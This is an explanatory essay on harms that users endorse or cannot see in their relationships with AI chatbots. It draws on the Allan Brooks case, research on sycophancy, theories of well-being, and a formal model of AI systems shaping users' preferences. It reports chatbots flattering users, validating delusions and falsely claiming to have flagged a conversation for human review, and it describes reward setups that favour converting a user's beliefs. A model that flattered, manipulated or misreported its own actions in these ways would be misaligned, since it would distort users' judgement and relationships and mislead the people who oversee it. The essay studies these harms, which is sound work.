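# Harms that users endorse or cannot see in their own relationship with an AI chatbot

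## What does it mean for a user to endorse a harm or fail to see it?

Some people who turn to AI chatbots for advice, company or encouragement are harmed when the chatbot flatters them or backs up a mistaken belief. They often cannot be relied on to report the harm, either because they have not noticed any change or because they have noticed it and are glad of it. Both kinds of harm are easy to miss, because anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot has hurt somebody usually starts by asking that person.

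### Allan Brooks, May 2025

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario and a single father of three, asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video with his son. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reconstructs the nineteen days that followed. Within 36 messages ChatGPT was ranking his musings with those of the most advanced physicists and philosophers. It soon credited him with a new branch of mathematics, "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time, and claimed that it broke the encryption that banks and governments depend on. Brooks had not finished high school and could not read the code he ran at the chatbot's suggestion. By 15 May he had written to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, ate little, slept badly, and scanned the line at his son's school for agents he feared had come to take him away.

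Brooks's case is useful here because he kept checking. Early in the first conversation he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." He asked repeatedly for three weeks. On 13 May he asked whether the whole thing was a role-play that existed only inside the conversation, which was close to an exact description of what was happening, and ChatGPT assured him that it was real. He also looked elsewhere. Four old friends saw screenshots and were enthusiastic about the new mathematics. When he asked Gemini leading questions, it drew a comparison with Einstein. His older brother did tell him to snap out of it. When Brooks told ChatGPT this, and that he was now playing the matter down in front of his brother, it replied with a long explanation of why he was not suffering from delusions of grandeur.

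Brooks told Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that his certainty began to weaken when almost none of the agencies and experts he had warned wrote back. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked, as a neutral hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was. Gemini put the odds at "approaching 0%". The theory had not changed since the Einstein comparison, but Brooks had asked about it differently. For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's messages into the other, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real.

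He then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later read the full transcript with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that ChatGPT replied several times that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT cannot do this. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the replies were insistent enough to make him wonder whether the company had added the feature since he left.

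Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The next gave general information about chatbot errors and advised him to press the thumbs-down button on bad answers. Milton quotes another reply that conceded a "critical failure" in the safeguards. But by Adler's account, several emails into the exchange, Brooks had no sign that his reports had reached anyone with the power to change things. He sued OpenAI that November. The company told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

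Adler also ran OpenAI's own detection tools over part of the transcript. These classifiers, which the company had published alongside research with the MIT Media Lab, each prompt a language model to answer one narrow question about a piece of conversation, such as whether the chatbot has used a pet name. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Milton gives the figures as 86% and 91%, and notes that they come from a single conversation of a little over 200 messages, out of an exchange of more than a million words.

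The classifiers are rough. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, validated each classifier in the first version of the set against only a small number of internal examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as precise readings of single interactions. They also warn of false positives in long chats, where one flagged message is enough to flag the whole chat. This should not affect Adler's percentages, which count messages. A bigger limit is that the classifiers measure the chatbot's text, not its effect on the reader. Steady agreement in a chat about recipes would also score high without harming anyone. The figures support Adler's complaint that OpenAI had a warning signal and had not connected it to the rest of its safety work, but they cannot show how much of Brooks's belief came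 from the chatbot's agreement.

A long exchange like this one, in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together, is called a delusional spiral. The term describes a pattern and is not a diagnosis. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, much as Adler had. A language model labelled the messages. On a sample of 560, its agreement with the researchers (a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was close to their agreement with one another (0.613), so the method is adequate. The selection of logs is a greater weakness, because every log came from users or relatives who already regarded the experience as harmful, many of them through a support group, and the researchers dropped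 logs that showed no sign of delusion. People who were in a spiral and thought it was going well had little reason to volunteer.

### Where the agreement comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have used the word for agreeing with a false claim, praising too much and withholding useful criticism, and that measured rates vary accordingly. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared language models' answers to requests for advice with answers from crowds of people. The models validated the user in 72% of cases against 22% for the crowd, avoided direct guidance in 66% against 21%, and left the user's framing unchallenged in 88% against 60%. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), reports sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which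 people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions. The first group counted warmth and indirectness, while Anthropic's classifier flagged failures to push back, hold a position under challenge, praise in proportion or speak frankly. A crowd of strangers is also a strict baseline, since most people's friends validate them more than strangers do.

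Training explains part of the tendency. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text, then shows people pairs of answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores answers to predict which ones people would choose. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores reflect what people liked when they read the answers, which usually but not always overlaps with what is true or useful to them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models often favoured well-written answers that affirmed a user's misconception over accurate ones that contradicted it.

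Once a chatbot is in use, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers provide more evidence of the same kind, which companies can use in further training. An April 2025 update made ChatGPT so fawning that OpenAI withdrew it. Brooks asked his question about pi roughly a week later, so the withdrawn version cannot explain his case.

A second April change may have mattered more. According to Milton, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on details from a user's previous chats. The product also keeps saved memories, which are notes about the user that the user can inspect and edit. Both features add text to the model's input, alongside the current conversation, without retraining the model. Two people who type the same question therefore give the model different inputs, and the difference grows with use. Brooks had mentioned that he always felt destined for something greater, and ChatGPT's replies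 could now build on that.

Milton treats the memory change as part of the cause. That is plausible, but nobody has compared Brooks's conversation with the same conversation run without memory, and Phang and colleagues list the effect of memory as an open question. They suggest that memory might help a chatbot give better support, or might contribute to what they call social reward hacking, in which a model exploits emotional and social cues to win the user's approval.

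It is hard for anyone else to see what the user sees. A wife who opens her own ChatGPT to find out what her husband is so excited about gets responses shaped by her own chat history, not his. Professional testers have a similar problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that tests almost never use the chat apps where people hold these conversations, and that testers usually send their questions through the API, the connection built for software developers. The paper's own audit covers both routes, but its conversations run for 20 turns, whereas Brooks's lasted some 300 hours.

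### Four cases

Delusion is the most extreme of these harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, a figure Michigan Public could not verify, and most effects of flattering chatbots occur among other users. We can sort these effects by asking whether the person notices the effect and whether they judge it good. People can only answer the second question about effects they have noticed, and they can answer it in three ways.

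| Does the person notice the effect? | Do they judge it good? | Case |
|---|---|---|
| No, or they do not connect it with the chatbot | The question does not arise | Unnoticed harm |
| Yes | No, and they wish it had not happened | Regret |
| Yes | No, but they think the gain worth it | Known cost, accepted |
| Yes | Yes | Endorsed harm |

These are states, and a person can pass from one to another in an afternoon, as Brooks did on 24 May.

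A user can notice a chatbot's flattery and still miss the harm it does. In the middle of his spiral, Brooks remarked to ChatGPT on what a "hype man" it had become, but he did not see what it was doing to him. He felt afraid, but thought this was because he was being watched. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* has a more ordinary example. A woman named Amanda was dating a man who said he could not be serious. For four months she asked ChatGPT why he behaved as if he were, and it replied that he was putting up a false boundary to protect himself from very serious feelings. She took the replies as proof. After a date in June, she never heard from him again. This is one anecdote, and people also misread reluctant partners without a chatbot.

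Quarrels may be an even more common case. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people who got flattering advice on personal disputes grew surer that they were right and less empathetic, yet still preferred the agreeable AI. To them, growing surer feels like understanding the quarrel. In OpenAI's own monitoring, AI judges that reviewed conversations found some faults in its models' behaviour that appeared imperceptible to users. An unnoticed fault need not be a harm, but the finding suggests that users won't catch every problem themselves.

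Regret is the simplest case. For example, an employee might show a chatbot an angry resignation letter, be told that it is brave and clear, send it, and a week later wish she had slept on it. She can say what happened, how the chatbot contributed, and that she regrets it. Regret can also come late and be prompted by something outside the conversation. James, a man in upstate New York, spent $900 on a computer to free what he believed was a sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI. He was still trying when he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognised himself in it.

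A user may knowingly accept a harm. Suppose a man whose marriage has just ended lies awake at three in the morning and types his grievances into a chatbot. He knows that it will take his side whatever he writes, and that he calls his sister less than he used to. He carries on because the nights are bad and his sister is asleep. (Brooks used ChatGPT in much this way after his marriage broke up in 2022, and Milton records no ill effect.) People accept similar trade-offs with drink, overtime and television, and others mostly leave them to it. But the man's choice is only as sound as his estimate of the harm. If he thinks he has lost a few phone calls, but has in fact lost the habit of telling anyone except the chatbot what is wrong, then he has not noticed part of the harm.

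Some people see what has happened to them and approve. A moderator of the Human Line, the support group that Brooks helped to found, told Michigan Public that the hardest members to deal with are those recently out of a spiral who still speak of their bot with reverence. People can also approve in milder ways without having been through a spiral. When Phang and colleagues surveyed some 4,000 ChatGPT users, a minority regarded the chatbot as a friend, and a minority found it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. Suppose that one of them stops accepting invitations, says openly that the chatbot is the reason, and reports that she has not been so calm in years. Her friends call this a harm, but she calls it the best thing that has happened to her lately. She may be right. To show otherwise, her friends would have to name something that has got worse for her, beyond their own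 loss of her company.

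## If the person is content, in what sense are they harmed?

Whether a contented person can be worse off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about that. Martin, an invented example, is fifty-eight, divorced, and lives alone. He used to spend Thursday evenings at a pub quiz with three friends, and on Saturdays he drove one of them, Tom, to dialysis. Four months ago he began spending his evenings with a chatbot. It praises his stories, takes his side against his old employer, and has agreed with his suspicion that his friends only invite him out of pity. He has left the quiz and often cancels on Tom. He says the chatbot has made him happier than he has been since the divorce.

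### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of self-interest into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils that person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

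A hedonist would find it hardest to call Martin's evenings a harm. If he is happier, he is better off, even though the admiration comes from software. But hedonists count happiness over a whole life. Martin could be happier this spring and less happy over the next ten years, for instance if the company changes the chatbot, or if he falls ill and nobody rings. To call the chatbot harmful, a hedonist has to predict a loss like this or claim that Martin is wrong about how he feels. Both are factual claims, and his friends may be no better placed than he is to make them.

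A desire theorist can explain the harm more easily. Parfit rejects the simplest version of the theory, on which any fulfilled desire improves a life, because it implies that I benefit if a sick stranger I once felt sorry for recovers, as I hoped, without my knowing. He gives more attention to the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. Some of these desires can go unfulfilled without the person noticing. In one of Parfit's examples, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off when others deceive him, even if he never finds out. In another, an exile who wanted above all to be a good parent will never learn that the upbringing he gave his children ruined their lives. Similarly, if Martin wants an honest opinion of his stories and gets flattery, he is worse off even if he never feels bad about it. This explanation depends on Martin wanting honesty, and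 some people want praise and don't much mind whether it is accurate.

Desires also conflict, so it matters how a theorist adds them up. Parfit imagines that someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will have an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we summed fulfilled desires by their strength, the injection would greatly improve your life. Parfit finds that implausible and prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. On his view, the injection does not improve your life, because you would rather not be an addict.

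Martin's wish to open the app each evening is like an addict's wish for a morning dose, so satisfying it every day is little evidence that the app is good for him. To establish that he is harmed, his friends would have to show that he would rather not live this way when he considers his life as a whole. As far as anyone can tell, he has considered it and approves.

An objective list theorist can call the case a harm most directly. Parfit's sample list of bad things includes deception and manipulation, and many people would add the loss of friends. This argument assumes that the list is right and that the chatbot's company does not supply the good that friendship supplies. Martin can dispute both assumptions. Parfit closes with a composite view, on which things like knowledge and mutual love do a person good only when the person also strongly wants them, and enjoyment does little good without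 them. This view supports Martin's friends less than they might hope, because although the software's admiration may do him little good, so would Thursday evenings that he sat through out of duty.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument that contentment is not enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. Someone connected to it would feel she was writing a great poem, or loving someone who loved her back, and would not know she was in a machine. Most people say they would refuse to connect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of the students in one study by Dan Weijers refused. These refusals would be hard to explain if people cared only about how life feels from the inside.

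For decades, philosophers treated people's refusal to enter the experience machine as a decisive argument against hedonism, but since about 2010 the argument has looked weaker. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had not accepted the terms of the story, and worried, for example, that the machine would break down. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that people refuse mainly because they prefer things to stay as they are. When researchers ask people to imagine that they have been in the machine all along, fewer choose reality. Weijers also asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life connected, and 55% chose the machine. De Brigard (2025) restates this objection in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* and adds risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing.

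Defenders of Nozick have responded with cases that don't involve a choice to plug in. Shelly Kagan compares two businessmen whose lives feel identical. One has a loving family and the respect of his colleagues, while everyone around the other is pretending for personal gain. Most people judge the deceived man's life worse. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral feelings distort this judgement, since the undeceived man's life also does more good in the world. A second reply is that preferring the real life means giving up no happiness. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters will pick it, so the choice is weak evidence of how much reality matters.

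Martin's case fits none of these examples closely. Unlike the businessman, he knows what he is talking to, though the chatbot may mislead him about particular things, such as his stories or his friends' motives. Status quo bias could affect everyone involved. His friends may find his evenings bleak partly because they aren't used to spending evenings that way, and Martin may defend his evenings partly because, after four months, they have become his routine.

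### What he would want if he knew

We can keep desire as the standard and still correct for ignorance by asking what someone would want if they were fully informed. Parfit takes the classic formula from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. On this formula, a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to them.

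This formula works well for delusional spirals. Allan Brooks wanted to alert the authorities only because he believed he had made a discovery, and he stopped wanting to on the afternoon he learned he hadn't. In Martin's case, the formula gives his friends specific things to find out, such as whether he knows that Tom asks after him and whether he has pictured an ordinary day ten years from now.

The formula cannot show that Martin is harmed if he learns all this and still prefers the chatbot. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in applied mathematics but would rather count blades of grass. If the man knows exactly what he is giving up, an informed-desire theorist has to accept that counting grass may be best for him. Sidgwick would reject that conclusion because he also required a person's desires to be in harmony with reason, which brings back the judgement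 of value that the formula avoided.

In practice, nobody can ask the fully informed Martin what he thinks, and his friends may also be tempted to assume that he would agree with them.

### Adaptive preferences

Perhaps the trouble lies in where his preference came from. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fox to ask why we should judge a society's justice by how well it satisfies people's wants, when people tend to adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so he loses nothing by going without them, but he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Philosophers call a preference formed this way an adaptive preference. For Elster, the process is unconscious and eases the pain of wanting something one cannot have.

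Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which measures how well people's lives go by what they are actually able to do and be. Its literature uses a broader idea of adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as subjective well-being higher than a person's objective circumstances warrant. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for policy, including some that women have held about their own lives. To limit the paternalism in this, she argues that politics should aim to make people able to do certain things and leave them to choose whether to do them. She concedes that her idea of choice is demanding and that many people's actual reasoning does not match it.

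Martin's friends kept inviting him, and a chatbot agreed with his low opinion of them. This isn't Elster's mechanism, in which the fox decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. Martin would fit it if his friends had drifted away and he had then decided that he had never much liked them. Calling his preference "adaptive" may therefore mislead, because it suggests that a shortage of friends produced the preference, when flattery may have done so.

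Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women in poor countries, gives a stronger reason for care with the label. Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* collects statements by researchers that girls in Vietnam and sub-Saharan Africa cannot make decisions or imagine expressing their own opinions. Such descriptions can silence the people they describe, because once outsiders have decided that someone cannot judge her own life, they can take anything she says in its defence as further evidence that she can't.

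*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes three mistakes that she thinks outsiders make, and Martin's friends could make all of them. They may treat his choice as a considered preference when he is only making the best of what he has. They may overlook a trade-off, for instance if he has given up company to escape the humiliation of the quiz. And they may mistake an unfamiliar life for a deprived one, though plenty of people live well with few friends.

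Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that work against flourishing, and if the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. The last criterion makes the claim partly testable, because it implies that Martin would change his mind if he had kinder company and a chance to talk things over. Khader wants outsiders to work out with the person what flourishing means, which at least requires them to listen. Her reviewer asks why a reasonable choice made in bad conditions should count as a defective preference at all. That seems the right question for many lonely users, who may have nothing wrong with their preferences but too few people to see.

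### When the chatbot has changed the judge

So far Martin's preferences have served as a standard, if a flawed one. But suppose the conversations changed those preferences. A year ago he valued frankness and thought people who avoided their friends were cowards. Now he values peace and finds frank people rude. His present life is a failure by his old values but is going well by his new ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also change her core preferences or goals. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) asks her audience to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire, when their friends and family have all done it and say it is wonderful. Paul argues, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2017),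 that relying on their word alone seems suspect because they now have vampires' preferences. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) applies her question to technology and asks whether our preferences before or after becoming users should guide us.

Martin is in a worse position than Paul's chooser because he never faced such a choice; he only downloaded an app. Neither the earlier Martin nor the present one is a good judge. The earlier Martin had never spent a contented evening with the chatbot and did not know what he was condemning, while the present Martin may approve of the relationship because it changed his preferences. But we cannot disqualify him for that change alone, since falling in love also changes people, and we still think a man in love can say whether he is happy.

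*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the standard model of an AI system that learns by reward, a single reward function scores each step, and the system tries to maximize the total score. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ the person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same step can then score well in one state and badly in another, so a designer has to decide which states' scores to add up.

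In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. Before he believes, Bob scores being shown them at −100, and once he believes, he scores it at +100 each time. R(θ, t) is the score that Bob in state θ gives to step t, where θ₀ is his state at the start, θₜ is his state at step t, and θₙ is his state at the end.

| Whose scores count | What the system maximises | What happens to Bob |
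|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Σ R(θ₀, t) | The system leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer it keeps him one |
| Bob at each moment | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The system converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob at the end | Σ R(θₙ, t) | The system converts him even if it has only one step |
| Every Bob who could exist | Any plan that each of them likes at least as much as doing nothing | The system does nothing |

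The second row's result follows because the first exposure lowers the total by 100, the second restores it, and the third raises it above where it started. Carroll and colleagues expect the third row to give the system even more of a "carte blanche" for influence than the second, because it ignores every objection Bob had along the way. They add that the usual training on human preferences resembles the third row, since people judge answers they have already read, and so this training may reward a chatbot for flattering them.

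Letting the earlier self decide also has faults. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. A system that followed his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even after he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues also consider judging by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, but without it Martin might have grown lonelier every year, and that loneliness might have shaped his preferences.

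Their own proposal, in the last row, permits only influence that every possible self would welcome or at least not mind. It protects Bob, but it is so cautious that in many of their examples the system may do nothing at all.

Carroll and colleagues also observe that our judgement can reverse if we keep Bob's numbers and change the story, which I think matters more for Martin than any row of the table. If the story were about a choir instead of conspiracy theories, and a shy man dreaded the first rehearsal at −100 but loved each later one at +100, most of us would be glad that something pushed him to go. The person's selves approve and disapprove in the same order in both stories. The stories differ in whether the new Bob believes something false and in what he has lost or gained by his own standards, and the scores don't record either of these.

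### What later regret is worth

A user who never regrets his months with a chatbot may still have been harmed by them, although people often treat later regret, or the lack of it, as the test of harm. Parfit shows why a lack of regret doesn't settle the question. He imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. If he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other. He concludes that even if someone is glad of his whole life, another life could have been better for him.

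Regret is hard to interpret because, as Howard argues in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, it can be warranted even when nobody made a mistake. She defines regret as painful self-reproach over a bad choice, with a wish to undo the choice and an intention to act differently next time. If you sell a lottery ticket for $20 when it has a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars, you have made a good choice, since the ticket was worth about $10. If the ticket then wins, you will still reasonably regret selling it.

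Regret can also come from changed values. Howard discusses patients who chose a gruelling form of chemotherapy with a stem cell transplant because the alternative seemed to be death. A significant number said afterwards that they would not consent to it again. The treatment had changed what mattered to them, so their regret does not show that they chose wrongly by their earlier values.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found users who sent personal messages the chatbot had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". These users may well have discovered that the messages did not speak for them, but some may have been in the position of the ticket seller. A man whose chatbot-drafted love letter fails has a motive to disown it, and he might have thought it sounded just like him if it had worked.

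Other people and the media also influence a person's later judgment. Someone who leaves a delusional spiral may join a support group, read news coverage and talk to relatives who opposed the chatbot. These may help him see clearly, but they also shape how he understands what happened. If the chatbot's influence is a reason to doubt Martin's present approval, we should also ask whether these influences are a reason to doubt any later regret.

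Regret is still evidence of harm, and sometimes strong evidence. Brooks's regret rested on the fact that his mathematics was wrong, which was as true on 23 May as on 24 May. By contrast, someone who says only that he now finds those months embarrassing has told us that his values have changed. Regret also counts for more if the earlier self would have shared it. If Martin one day regrets dropping Tom, and the Martin of two years ago would have been ashamed of it, then only the Martin who was talking to the chatbot every night disagrees.

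### Tests that survive the disagreement

To argue that Martin's contentment is an endorsed harm, his friends can start by asking whether it rests on a false belief, without settling which theory of well-being is true. Suppose he thinks his friends pity him, but their messages to one another make it plain that they don't. On the Success Theory, this error is bad for him if he wants to know the truth about his friends. On many objective lists, it is bad for him whether or not he wants to know. For a hedonist, it is bad only if it makes him less happy, as Brooks's belief did by causing him weeks of fear. But even a hedonist should give less weight to Martin's own comparison of the chatbot with his friends, because Martin is wrong about his friends. This test works best on matters that someone can check, and is much less useful for deciding whether his stories are any good.

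The next thing to look for is the loss of something Martin himself values. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment as false beliefs, value judgements that are not the person's own, or actions that go against his values. By values they mean the lasting principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. So his friends should ask him what he cares about now, and not judge him by what they care about. If he still says that a decent man doesn't let his friends down, and he has cancelled on Tom for six Saturdays out of eight, then he is failing by his present standard, however cheerful he is. If he has stopped caring about that, the test gives no clear answer, and his friends face the problem of the two Martins again. They can still ask, in Nussbaum's spirit, whether he could go back if he wanted to. Someone who can no longer get through an evening in company has lost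 something that both Martins might want.

Deciding whether other people are harmed does not require a theory of what is good for Martin. If Tom misses dialysis because Martin did not come, Tom is worse off, even if Martin's life is going better than ever. The quiz team missing Martin and starting to lose would not be enough to count as harm, because he had no obligation to spend his Thursdays with them.

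## Why does flattery go unnoticed by the person being flattered?

If Martin's friends asked him whether the chatbot flatters him, he might sincerely say that it is kind about his stories and fair about everything else. He can see the kindness and allow for it. But he can't see that the chatbot takes his side against his old employer more readily than a neutral listener would, because he hasn't asked a neutral listener and doesn't know what one would say.

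### Advice that seems fair

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 questions and statements about things people had done or were considering. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed the action.

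That figure is almost certainly a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The human rate was therefore 0%, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so that gap must be in points. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

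Reddit votes are an odd way to judge right and wrong, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid online raters. The wording of the endorsements is more useful for Martin's case. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said no, called the intention to clean up "commendable", and described the lack of bins as unfortunate, since people normally expect them. Its reply considers the person's motive and appeals to a norm without gushing, much as a fair-minded stranger might.

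The poster couldn't have caught this by checking facts, because the reply contains hardly any. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. It can even take the form of disagreement, as when someone says they think they did something wrong and a chatbot replies that they did what was right for them.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants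 discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

| Approving reply compared with disapproving reply | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
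|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When the participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

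Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They had more trust in the competence and integrity of the approving chatbots and said they were more likely to use them again. They often described these chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, approval influenced people more if they thought the adviser was objective, though finding a reply convincing may have led them to call it objective. Either way, someone who asks a chatbot for an outside view and believes they got one has no reason to look for another.

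Every participant in these experiments met either approval or disapproval, so the difference between the groups may come as much from the critical chatbot lowering people's confidence as from the flattering one raising it. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. Nobody established who had been in the right in the conflicts people discussed in the live chats. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in the study's 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes ones. Some of those 800 people had presumably done nothing wrong, and for them the disapproving chatbot gave the bad advice.

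The outcomes are also intentions that participants reported minutes after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they apologised later. The drop in willingness to make amends was much smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, which is to be expected because people in real conflicts already knew the other person and had lived through the quarrel. The live chat is still the best evidence of the three for ordinary use, because the researchers checked that their approving chatbot endorsed actions about as often as commercial ones do.

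### Pleasant replies and persuasive ones

Political topics provide a different test because the chatbot can supply facts about them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people hold short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), the researchers instructed one chatbot to validate the participant's views and another to question them. In the first two experiments, some participants talked to a chatbot with no such instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

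People preferred the validating chatbot, and talking to it made their views more extreme (by 2.68 percentage points) and more certain (by 4.04 points). They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The questioning chatbot made views less extreme (by 2.28 points) and less certain. These effect sizes, reported by Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, are modest. Hedrih noted in January 2026 that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

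Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both were following instructions to lean one way. This may be a reasonable inference rather than vanity. People who are fairly sure of a view have grounds to think that a source that shares it is accurate and one that disputes it is not, just as someone who knows the way home would doubt a map that showed a different route. But the same reasoning leads people to rate a chatbot that agrees with everyone as very fair.

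In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts. Some chatbots argued with facts, and others only validated or only disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating version ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no difference. Enjoyment, however, came from the validation. So, at least on political questions, the validation people could feel was mostly not what changed their views. Someone who discounts compliments but takes each fact at face value can still be misled, because the chatbot may state only true facts and leave out the ones on the other side.

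Many people do notice compliments. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users said to one another about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Many found it irritating, especially the flattering opening lines that delayed the answer. Much less of the discussion was about effects on the user. About 1.4% of it dealt with addiction, and about 0.26% of users worried about inflated self-importance or a distorted self-image. Some of these worries were about other people, as when one user complained that ChatGPT had deluded "people" into thinking they were the next genius.

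People can notice that one chatbot agrees more than another and still misjudge why. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Five of the 24 participants noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Another noticed the sycophancy itself, observing that the less sycophantic chatbot warned of mistakes more often while the other "just validated my ideas", but wondered whether their own prompts had caused the difference. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as less reliable because it had identified a problem that they still did not believe in. The study is small, but it shows that a warning can lower a user's trust in the chatbot that gives it.

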